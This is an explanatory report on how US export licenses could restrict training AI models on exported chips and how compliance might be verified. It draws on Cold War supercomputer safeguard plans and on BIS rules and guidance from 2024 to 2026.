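# Limits on what may be trained on exported AI chips, and how compliance could be verified

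## What does a chip export license control, and what does training a model involve?

An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item to another country. The United States requires one for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors that companies use in data centers to build and run AI models. A license can include license conditions, which are terms that bind the exporter or the recipient after the goods have shipped. For instance, a condition may bar the recipient from renting the chips to certain companies, or from training the most capable kind of model on them. Conditions give a government an option between unrestricted sales and no sales, but they are of little use if nobody can tell whether the recipient complies.

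In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licenses under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses.

### Who needs a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*, the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) that sets out ten kinds of forbidden conduct, allows a person to ship an item without a license unless some provision requires one. Whether a license is required depends on five facts: how the Commerce Control List classifies the item, where it is going, who will use it, what they will use it for, and what else the parties are doing, such as financing a weapons project. Advanced AI chips have their own entry on that list, 3A090.

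A license requirement can apply to three kinds of movement, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines separately. An export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as sending a server from Texas to Malaysia. A reexport takes an item from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer sends the server on to Indonesia. A transfer (in-country) is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country, as when the buyer sells the server to another company in Kuala Lumpur. Read literally, this last definition also covers an owner who keeps the same chips in the same racks but uses them for a different purpose. Switching from running models to training them would then be a regulated event, at least where the license had described the permitted use that narrowly.

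Factories outside the United States make most AI chips, and the EAR apply to those chips through a foreign direct product rule. The version for advanced computing covers a foreign-made chip, whatever its destination, if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is the product of specified US technology or software. A sale from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in the Gulf can therefore require a US license even though the chip never enters the United States.

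Many of these duties depend on what a person knows, and the EAR define knowledge broadly. The definition includes positive knowledge that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur, and also "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts, so a seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes how, in July 2025, an exporter of chip-design tools agreed to a $140 million resolution over sales to China, through a guilty plea and a settlement with BIS. The settlement was based on what the company had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, as well as what it actually knew.

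The standard applies to an exporter who ignores warning signs, but not to one who sold chips in good faith to a distant operator and receives no signs of what the chips are computing. This limits its use in controlling training.

### Conditions, end-use controls and exceptions

Three legal instruments can each restrict or permit the use of a chip, and they are easy to confuse.

An end-use control requires a license because of what an item will be used for. Ordinary list-based controls, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* collects in part 742 of the EAR, depend instead on the item and its destination. The end-use controls are in part 744. One of them, in the March 2024 text of *Control Policy* (2024), restricts microprocessors for military end uses and military end users. A processor that could otherwise be exported to a country without a license can need one once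 the seller knows that an army will use it. End-use controls apply to everyone who deals in the item, even if no one has applied for a license.

A license exception is a standing authorization to ship, under published conditions, something that would otherwise need a license, so the exporter does not have to apply for one. With a few listed departures, exceptions lift only the first three of the ten prohibitions, which concern controlled items, foreign goods with American content, and foreign direct products. They generally do not authorize shipments to a forbidden end use.

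License conditions are specific to each license. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) section on issuing licenses, a license by default covers the items, end uses and parties that the applicant described in the application and any letters of explanation. BIS can use conditions to narrow that scope or add duties, and a condition can apply to the exporter or to another party to the transaction, such as a foreign buyer that runs a data center abroad. The exporter must send each condition in writing to the parties it applies to and, if the license requires it, collect their written acknowledgment.

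In the EAR, the licensee is the person to whom BIS issued the license, and in an export that person must be the exporter. In the following chapters, "licensee" instead means the foreign recipient or data center operator that the terms bind, and we say so wherever the exporter holds the license.

The ninth general prohibition makes it a violation to break a license condition or the terms of a license exception. The tenth prohibits anyone from selling, financing, storing, using or servicing an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur, so it could apply to a repair firm or a lender as well as the operator. BIS may also revoke a license without notice and order a shipment already on its way to turn back. Those two powers would do little about chips that have been running in a foreign data center for a year.

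License conditions also lapse if the item later becomes eligible for a license exception or for export without a license. The exporter and any foreign consignee who agreed to the conditions are then no longer bound by them, though they remain liable for earlier violations. AI chips age quickly and BIS has changed its thresholds several times, so a promise not to train on a given chip may end as soon as BIS decides the chip no longer needs a license.

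Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that it expected to refuse them. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau of chips below set limits on speed and memory bandwidth. The applicant has to certify a list of facts, for example that shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received. The application must also commit the receiving facility to manage and limit rented computing, "including AI model training and inference", so that unauthorized parties do not get access. It must list any remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate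 parent company has its headquarters there. These are representations in an application and not yet license conditions, but a license obtained with a false or misleading representation is void from the date of issue.

### How developers train a model

The Bureau of Industry and Security described training in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that the Commerce Department said four months later it would rescind. An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on its input. At first its outputs are largely meaningless. During training, the program processes large quantities of data while an optimization algorithm evaluates the outputs and adjusts the model weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how much each operation counts. The weights are the valuable result because model designs are often public or can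 be reverse engineered, and anyone who has the weights can run the model.

Training a language model, the dominant type of AI model, starts with pretraining, which has traditionally been the largest stage. The model processes a huge body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each batch of text, the training algorithm calculates how each weight contributed to the errors and adjusts all the weights slightly.

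Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of this work is running the model to produce attempts, with weight updates in between. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often by someone other than the original developer. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes. Inference is using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer questions or carry out work.

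Training a model and running it, which is called inference, use the same chips because in both cases the processor spends most of its time multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. Training runs the calculation forwards to get an output and then backwards to find the corrections, while inference only runs it forwards. Their scale and wiring can also differ. A large pretraining run spreads over thousands of chips that must exchange results continually, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which draws on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, treats fast links between chips as a key requirement for training the most advanced systems. But a chip built to train models will also run them, and an operator can switch between the two by loading different software.

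### Counting the computation

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, each of them a single addition or multiplication. For pretraining, a simple estimate serves well:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is the total computation in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many, which adds four. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token.

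For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, the estimate gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is roughly a third of the 10^26 operations at which a US executive order once required developers to report a model, as O'Gara and colleagues note.

In many recent models, each token passes through only part of the network, so N in the formula should count only the parameters used for a given token. The formula also leaves out the attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning, which use computation without changing any weights. If a developer does a lot of reinforcement learning, the pretraining figure can be well below the total computation used.

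Export rules need a measure of the chip as well as of the training run. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number it handles. The legal definition counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step, then doubles the count to match how manufacturers advertise speed. Nvidia rates the main server version of its H100 chip at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so its TPP is the same. Nvidia also quotes speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips certain zeros, but TPP is based on the lower "dense" speeds. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so its TPP is also under the limit of 21,000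 in the January 2026 rule.

TPP measures a chip's speed, and FLOP counts the operations in a training run, so relating the two requires knowing how long the chips run. If H100s sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, a plausible rate for a well-run cluster, the model in the example needs about a million chip-days, or about 105 days on 10,000 chips and 10.5 days on 100,000. Slower chips can do the same work if the owner uses more of them or runs them for longer. Limiting the speed of each chip therefore does not limit the size of a training run, which is one reason to consider conditions on how the chips are used.

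### What an inspector can see

Remote attestation is one of two technologies that come up repeatedly in proposals for checking such conditions. It is a signed statement from a device about its identity, its firmware or the software it is running. The device signs with a secret key that never leaves the hardware, and a distant party checks the signature against a certificate from the manufacturer. A valid signature shows that a genuine chip has loaded a particular program, but does not by itself show what the program was for.

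Confidential computing is hardware isolation intended to hide data and code from a machine's operator during processing. The chip keeps the work in a protected area and encrypts what leaves it. A customer normally asks for an attestation of that area before sending anything sensitive. The same isolation can keep a data center operator from seeing whether a customer is training a model, even when the operator is the party the license binds.

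The hardware is comparatively easy to control. O'Gara and colleagues point out that data and algorithms can be copied and shared around the world, while a chip is a physical object that one party can keep from another. They add that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced as of 2023. Under the January 2026 rule, an independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips before export, and BIS officials can travel abroad to verify that a shipment is where it should be. Inspectors can open crates, read serial numbers and measure a chip's speed, but they can't learn from these checks what the chips have been used for. A rack that has spent ten weeks training a prohibited model looks the same as one that has spent ten weeks answering customers' questions, and the operator may have copied the weights to another country and deleted them from the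 machine before an inspector arrives.

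## How did licenses restrict the use of supercomputers exported in the 1980s and 1990s?

From the mid-1980s, the United States let some foreign buyers have supercomputers, the fastest machines of the day, if they accepted rules about who could use the machine and which programs could run on it. Under the strictest terms, the manufacturer's employees worked in the buyer's computer center. These licenses are a close precedent for a condition against training on exported AI chips because they dealt with the same difficulty, which is that the same hardware can serve both permitted and prohibited uses. A supercomputer that forecast the weather could also help design a nuclear weapon.

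### The agreement with Japan

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls against the Eastern Bloc through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Some of the licenses they granted tied a computer to a civilian use. For example, the Ford administration let Control Data Corporation, an American manufacturer, sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart 1995), a study funded by the Commerce Department. The Carter and Reagan administrations then tightened the policy, partly because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and canceled several sales of powerful machines.

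In the early 1980s Japanese companies began to compete with American ones in supercomputers, so a buyer refused by the US government could try to buy from Japan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to control these exports jointly. For the next seven years they coordinated sales of the ten or so fastest machines, adding new models to the list if they exceeded 100 million floating-point operations per second. (One H100 chip does about ten million times as many, though on lower-precision numbers.) The US government published no rules. The Commerce Department informally worked out the safeguards for each sale with the few American manufacturers, who came to see its decisions as arbitrary and suspected that their Japanese rivals were treated more leniently.

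The controls covered domestic users as well as foreign buyers. The State Department's *Domestic Safeguards for Supercomputers* (1985), the minutes of an August 1985 meeting, refers to an existing international regime that barred nationals of CoCom's target countries from access to supercomputers. Japan had already refused about three dozen visa applications for that reason.

In 1991 the two governments replaced the list of machines with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (Mtops), a measure that also counts operations other than floating-point ones. Each government got 30 days to review the other's license applications. The safeguards had five levels, depending on the destination. Sales between the two countries needed no safeguards, and sales to major allies such as Britain faced minimal requirements. Buyers in countries such as South Korea and Sweden had to submit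 a safeguard plan, and buyers in a fourth group of countries also needed a certificate from their own government. Buyers in countries such as Iran faced every safeguard and would probably be refused a license.

### What a safeguard plan required

The Bureau of Export Administration, BIS's predecessor, listed 36 possible license conditions in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). A 2001 text of the regulations' *Part 742* lists the same 36 in its Supplement No. 3. After several agencies had reviewed an application, the Bureau told the exporter which conditions would apply. The foreign recipient then signed a plan accepting them. The importing country's export control authority certified the plan and promised to tell the United States about anything, such as a change of ownership, that might undermine it.

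The first conditions required the exporter to protect the computer from diversion during shipment and not to use carriers or facilities of countries that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The recipient needed written permission to resell or move the computer, or to change its users or uses. Only software that supported the approved uses could be shipped with the computer.

The recipient had to house the computer in one secure building and post security personnel there. The exporter had to station representatives on site, or keep them readily available, to guide the security personnel. A license could also require the exporter to provide staff for a set period to help run the center. The security personnel and the exporter's representatives together monitored the computer around the clock. The security personnel decided who was an acceptable user, opened accounts, assigned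 passwords and changed them at unpredictable intervals, sampled data at random, and read the usage logs every day. They could inspect any program and stop a run in progress to examine its output. The exporter's representatives had to be present for the most sensitive of these tasks. Only the representatives could see or change the operating system's source code or alter the password system.

Nationals of the listed terrorism-supporting countries could not have accounts or physical access without the Bureau's permission, and nobody could do work on the machine for them. For everyone else, the security staff limited physical access to the fewest people needed to run the machine and revoked the password of any user who broke the terms.

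The most detailed condition applied to the programs run on the machine. If a researcher at a weather center wanted to improve how its model handled rainfall, for example, the staff first had to verify that the project fitted the approved use. The researcher could then write, compile and test the new code in a development mode, where inspectors could look at it. To run it with the machine's full resources, the researcher needed a certificate from the security personnel and the exporter's representatives. The code was then locked, and any change needed new approval. For each certified job, the operating system recorded how the program behaved so the staff could build a statistical profile of it, a practice similar to what AI researchers now call workload classification.

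Other conditions limited outside access to the computer. The recipient needed permission to connect it to computers outside the center. Licenses generally forbade remote terminals. Where a license allowed them, a guard had to validate each user before the connection opened, the terminal could use only minimal computing resources, and outside data had to pass through a separate processor for examination. The exporter did all the maintenance and controlled a deliberately small stock of spare parts. The exporter could not transfer the technology for developing or producing the computer.

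Several parties checked compliance. The guards and the exporter's representatives wrote monthly reports. An independent consultant, approved by both governments and paid by the recipient, audited the computer's use every quarter. American officials or the exporter could inspect at short notice, at least once a year, and could analyze users' source code, inputs and outputs. The recipient had to report suspected violations to the exporter and its own government, and the exporter had to report them to the Bureau, which could suspend the license or stop the supply of spare parts. The license could also set a monthly limit on processor time, and the US government could require the exporter to monitor jobs over a remote connection.

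A steering committee of the importing country's nationals supervised the supercomputer center, and a technical committee with at least one of the exporter's employees approved every account. At a university or similar institution, experts from each department reviewed requests to use the machine and reported runs that were larger than expected.

Banks, insurers, airlines running reservation systems and similar businesses could usually get a shorter list of conditions if they used the computer only for that work, since a clerk entering transactions cannot write a weapons code. The Bureau estimated that each usage or authorization log would take five minutes and each monthly report 30 minutes. This estimate excludes the much larger cost of guards and resident engineers.

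### The Cray sold to India

India wanted a US supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a deadlock of about a year, the two countries reached a tentative agreement on safeguards, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Officials on both sides still called the deal far from certain. The $15 million machine would be the first of its kind sold to a non-Western country, and India said it wanted at least two.

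The negotiations seem to have limited the machine's power as well as its use. In the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987), a record of written questions in India's upper house, Krishna Kaul asked whether American reluctance to sell the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 had forced India to take the less powerful, single-processor X-MP/14. The X-MP/14 went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi, which dates the machine's dedication to March 25, 1989, more than two years after the tentative agreement.

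Only an outline of the conditions is public. Martin and Raghuram (1996) wrote in *Fray over Cray*, an article in an Indian environmental magazine, that the United States had sold India the supercomputer grudgingly, kept it under direct American security until 1994 and blocked its use in space and nuclear research. This fits the list of 36, which provides for restricted uses and resident staff. There seems to be no public record of what the guards and inspectors found, or of whether anyone tried to run a forbidden program, so it is unclear whether the supervision would have caught a violation. The sale does show that a buyer government would accept five years of foreign supervision inside a public institution in exchange for a machine it could not get elsewhere.

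That willingness depended on scarcity, which did not last. By 1994 India's National Aerospace Laboratory was offering its own machine, and the head of the team told Down To Earth (*Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*, 1994) that it matched the Cray's computing power for 5 million rupees instead of 200 million. The weather forecasters were not yet convinced, but a domestic machine of even roughly that power would have come with no foreign conditions.

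Slow approval also hurt sellers. The website article *delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021) describes a $10 million supercomputer, apparently meant for India, that Cray built but never delivered because of regulatory delay.

### Higher thresholds and country tiers

In 1991, a threshold of 195 Mtops covered only the largest machines, but desktop workstations soon counted as supercomputers too. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed thresholds obsolete, though the main panel did not adopt the appendix as part of its findings. The Clinton administration proposed raising the threshold to 2,000 Mtops in 1993 and settled with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994.

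Goodman and colleagues then tried to give the threshold a firmer basis. They argued that controls make sense only if important military problems require such computers, hostile countries have the skill to use them for those problems, and the computers have features that make control possible. These conditions give a range for the threshold. The lower end is the performance of machines so small, numerous and widely sold that no government can keep track of them, and the upper end is the performance that the least demanding of the important military applications requires. In mid-1995 they put the lower end at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. That would put it above the start of a cluster of military research applications, at about 7,000 Mtops, and below a cluster of military operations, such as battlefield surveillance, at about 10,000.

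The January 1996 rule followed the same reasoning. The Bureau of Export Administration expected computers of up to 7,000 Mtops to be widely available within two years, and saw many strategic uses for computers of 10,000 Mtops or more. The rule sorted every country into one of four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Computers that needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | None |
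| 2 | South Korea, Singapore, Poland, South Africa | Above 10,000 Mtops |
| 3 | India, China, Russia, Israel, United Arab Emirates | Above 2,000 Mtops for military, nuclear, chemical, biological or missile users and uses; above 7,000 for all others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | From 6 Mtops for Sudan and Syria; generally all computers for the rest |

In less than five years, the level above which an ordinary civilian buyer in India or China could face supercomputer safeguards had risen about 36-fold, from 195 to 7,000 Mtops. Sales without a license had no safeguard plan, so the higher thresholds left fewer buyers under supervision. The General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, found in *Export Controls* (1998) that the number of computer licenses had declined from 395 a year. In fiscal year 1997, the Commerce Department approved 20 licenses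 for high-performance computers, worth $57.5 million, and refused one.

GAO also criticized the reasoning behind the rule. It argued that the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues lacked evidence that the machines were uncontrollable and had not assessed how countries of concern could use them militarily. In a companion review, GAO found that tier 3 countries could not get computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers without restriction, because subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the policy before the Senate by citing the speed of technological progress (*Testimony of William A. Reinsch*, 1998).

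The two sides were partly addressing different questions. GAO's finding about foreign suppliers shows that the United States still controlled the supply. Goodman and colleagues were also concerned with distribution, because once a manufacturer sells thousands of small machines through many dealers, some will reach a forbidden buyer no matter who made them. GAO was right that Goodman and colleagues had no figures for how often this happened. The argument was still unresolved in 2000, when GAO told Congress that it could not assess the next increase because no law or regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable."

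### The Russian weapons laboratories

Despite the 1996 rule, Russia's two main nuclear weapons laboratories obtained American computers without export licenses in 1996 and 1997. Silicon Graphics supplied Chelyabinsk-70, and a Russian subsidiary of IBM supplied Arzamas-16. The IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 1998.

Under the rule, a seller could ship a computer of up to 7,000 Mtops to a civilian customer in Russia without a license, but needed one above 2,000 Mtops if the customer worked on nuclear weapons. The seller had to decide which kind of customer it had. In this case, the answer was hardly secret. *High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994), which had examined whether such machines could be controlled, listed its co-author Ivan Sofronov as head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16.

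These sales had no license and therefore no safeguard plan, so they provide no evidence about whether logs and resident engineers could expose misuse. They do show that strict conditions can be irrelevant if the seller misjudges or deliberately ignores who the customer is. A ban on training that applied only to some customers, or only above some quantity of chips, would have the same weakness.

Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal year 1998, which the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998) put into effect. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and officials had to visit the machines afterwards. The restrictions also burdened buyers who had done nothing wrong. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reported that new American approval requirements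 would probably delay a replacement for the weather service's aging Cray. In August 1999, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) raised the thresholds again.

### One supervised machine and a fleet of rented chips

Goodman and colleagues thought the Cold War controls had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" because there were few known cases of a hostile country secretly acquiring and using a Western supercomputer. This is good evidence that the controls kept supercomputers out of hostile countries, but weak evidence that licensed machines were used only as permitted, since a forbidden calculation hidden inside an approved job would be discovered only if an inspector recognized it.

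The safeguards were most likely to work at a site like the New Delhi weather center, where one machine in one building ran much the same forecasting program every day. A resident engineer could learn what normal use looked like and spot an unfamiliar program.

A data center that rents AI chips has none of these advantages. Its customers connect remotely, which the old conditions generally prohibited, and they constantly write and change their own programs. If a data center ran 10,000 jobs a day and each took five minutes to review, the reviews would take about 833 hours a day, which would require more than 100 full-time reviewers. Five minutes is also too short to understand an unfamiliar program. Many customers would refuse to let a foreign manufacturer's staff read their code and data, and confidential computing exists partly to prevent such access.

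The old rules also treated each computer as a separate unit. Goodman and colleagues paid little attention to clusters of networked machines, but recommended studying what they would mean for export controls. A frontier training run depends on such a cluster, so rules applied to one machine at a time would miss it.

In April 2006, before AI chips became an issue, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the list of 36 conditions from the regulations and used a shorter standard plan, which it described in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The standard terms no longer required resident vendor staff, and most commercial users only had to sign a certification. The plan forbade the recipient to increase performance by aggregating or upgrading equipment without permission. It required two years of usage records and, where BIS allowed remote access, an audit trail and a signed undertaking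 from every remote user. As of August 2026, the Export Administration Regulations still required a safeguard plan for high-performance computers.

The shorter plan also defined "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program. This excluded people who only retrieved stored data or entered transactions into an approved program. The definition fits rented AI chips well. By analogy, a company that rents the chips and loads its own software would have computational access, but a person who only sends questions to a model run by the data center would not. A license could therefore require checks only on customers who load their own software.

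The monthly limit on processor time may be more useful now than it was then. A weapons calculation could be small enough to hide among weather forecasts, and Goodman and colleagues suspected that computers beyond the reach of export controls could already handle most of the military applications. Frontier training is much harder to hide. The example in the previous chapter used 10,000 H100s for about 105 days, so an inspector with reliable records of how much computing each customer used could look for missing chip-hours without reading any code.

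## Which US rules and licenses have restricted training itself?

No published US rule or license term appears to ban frontier training itself, meaning training a model with about as much computation as the most capable models of the day. The rules that BIS has published since October 2024 limit how many chips some foreign data centers may hold, ask operators to report on their customers, and restrict training on behalf of certain foreign companies. One of these rules, from January 2025, would have stopped data centers in allied countries from renting out chips for frontier training to customers from most of the world, but the government dropped it before anyone had to comply. Individual licenses may go further, but BIS does not publish them.

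### Validated data centers

A validated end user (VEU) is a foreign company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS had already given this status to some companies in China and India. The Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (October 2024) extended the program to data centers in countries where AI chips needed a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. BIS expected about ten applications.

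An applicant had to name its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it, and describe its plans for logging activity and how much computing each end use required. Its government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. If the reviewing agencies agreed, BIS sent an approval letter with case-specific conditions. In the rule's examples, a data center might have to admit American inspectors or bar anyone working for a company on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that need a license to receive controlled items. It might also have to promise not to provide computing power "above prohibited thresholds" to entities or countries of concern.

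The rule leaves those thresholds to be set in the letters. A low enough threshold would stop a customer from training a frontier model, even without an explicit limit on training, because training one on so few chips would take years.

Each validated data center also had to report to BIS every January and July. Depending on its letter, the report would cover the chips it held, when they arrived, how it was using its computing power, who its customers were, and what they used. BIS could ask to see the underlying records and visit the site. These reports could have revealed a large training run, but operators described their own use, and the rule did not specify a unit such as chip-hours. An operator could perhaps have satisfied the rule by writing "model development" next to a customer's name.

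### The AI Diffusion Rule

Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world but relaxed that requirement for some buyers. Companies from the United States and 18 allies, such as Japan and Germany, could generally receive chips in those countries without a license. BIS would normally still refuse licenses for restricted-country companies, meaning those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Most other countries, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced restrictions between these two levels.

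For this middle group, BIS mainly limited the number of chips, with the limits set in TPP, the measure of chip speed from the first chapter. The table below converts the limits into H100s and shows how long that many chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP, the amount of training at which the rule began to control a model's weights. The calculation again assumes that the chips sustain 40 percent of their peak speed, so the run takes about 2.9 million H100-days.

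| Limit for buyers in the middle group | TPP | H100s | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a license, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| Ordinary licenses, per country through 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 59 days |
| Validated company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 73 days |
| Validated company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 9 days |

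BIS set the limits for validated companies about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It meant to keep buyers in the middle group a year behind the frontier while letting them develop any less advanced model. The limits would not have capped training runs at a fixed size. A company with 40,000 H100s could pass 10^26 FLOP in less than three months. To do the same under ordinary licenses, one owner would have had to gather a whole country's allocation in one cluster, which is less likely, though the allocation did not forbid it.

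Cloud companies from the United States and its allies could apply for a broader status that let them build data centers in the middle group of countries. They could put up to 25 percent of their computing power outside the allied countries, and up to 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. These rules limited where a company could build large clusters, regardless of what it used them for.

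The rule's most direct restriction on training applied in the allied countries. Before receiving chips without a license, a buyer there had to sign a certification. Among other things, the buyer promised not to rent the chips to certain companies for training models above the rule's threshold unless BIS agreed. This covered any company that was located or headquartered outside the allied group, or whose ultimate parent was. The threshold came from the rule's control on model weights, which covered unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those that the best published models had surpassed.

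For example, a Japanese data center could have trained its own frontier model or rented chips to a French company to train one. It could also have let a Brazilian company run any model or train one below the threshold, but it would have needed permission to let that company train a larger one. The restriction therefore depended on both the size of the training run and the nationality of the customer.

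The rule's wording was not quite consistent. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the promise as covering rented access "sufficient to train" such a model, which could include a large cluster rented only for inference. The certification itself covered access "for training" such a model, so the customer's purpose mattered. The certification's wording is narrower and harder to check, because an operator can count the chips it rents out more easily than it can learn what customers use them for.

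The rule also required little checking. The buyer signed the certification once, and the exporter had to send it to BIS only if the buyer's chips reached a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. The buyer did not have to report later on what its customers had trained.

The rule removed the requirement for validated data centers to describe how they and their customers were using the computing power. They still had to report their stock of chips twice a year, and those in the middle group still had to list their customers. BIS also added requirements on other matters, such as avoiding ties to foreign military and intelligence services and ending dependence on Chinese-made AI chips. Some applicants had to explain how they would verify that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers.

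The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents almost the whole US chip industry by revenue, strongly objected that India and Luxembourg would get the same allocation, and that a single large cloud company could use up a country's share. It also argued that the rule reached mainstream products regardless of what a buyer did with them. The association has an interest in selling more chips, but this last criticism accurately describes the method, since BIS was trying to prevent one use by limiting the supply for every use.

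BIS announced the end of the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before exporters would have had to comply, so no buyer had yet had to sign the certification. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule. Alper and Nellis, reporting for Reuters in March 2026, wrote more cautiously that the administration "said it rescinded" it. The October 2024 data center program was a separate rule, so rescinding the later rule would return the program to its earlier form, including the reports on use.

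### The May 2025 guidance on training

On the same day, BIS published guidance that deals with training by name. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) concludes that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programs in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It then describes three situations in which someone may need a license:

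- A seller ships advanced chips to a company, such as a foreign cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a party headquartered in one of those countries.
- A cloud provider already has the chips, and someone transfers them (a change of use or user is enough), knowing that the recipient will use them to train models for such a party.
- An American provides support or performs a contract, knowing that the work may assist such training. This could apply to an engineer who helps run the cluster, even if the engineer never ships anything.

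In all three, the person must also know that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, or by a military-intelligence user. The guidance describes training only in general terms and gives no threshold in FLOP or chips.

The size of the run therefore doesn't matter. Suppose a data center in Malaysia uses 50 chips to train a small model that analyzes intercepted messages for a Chinese intelligence agency. The seller needs a license if it knows about the plan. If the same data center trains one of the world's largest models for a Chinese retailer, and the seller has no sign of a military connection, the guidance does not call for a license, though other rules might still require one.

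In practice the line is less clear, partly because the EAR define "knowledge" broadly. BIS also warned that it could add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that "could support" weapons or military intelligence, even if they had broken no rule. Few data centers could withstand losing access to American chips, so a cautious one might refuse all training for Chinese customers.

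Companion guidance, as reproduced by Crowell & Moring, lists as a warning sign a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China. It also advises sellers to ask new customers to certify the end use and to get a written statement from the data center that it has the power and cooling to run the chips. It describes visits by the supplier or an independent auditor as a "best practice." It recommends extra scrutiny of data centers of 10 megawatts or more because of the training they could support. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power roughly 7,000 of them. That many would take about 14 months to perform 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would catch clusters well below the size needed to train a frontier model quickly.

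The guidance doesn't require regular reports to BIS. But according to the law firm, if a company broke the rules after failing to update its checks, BIS might treat that failure as an aggravating factor. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China and the November 2026 remote-access rule also deal mainly with who may use the chips, which the next chapter covers.

### The licenses for the Gulf

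With the Diffusion Rule gone, the government negotiated large sales to the Gulf one by one. In November 2025 it approved exports to two AI companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* confirms that each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements." *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) adds that BIS was still discussing those requirements with the two companies and would monitor compliance.

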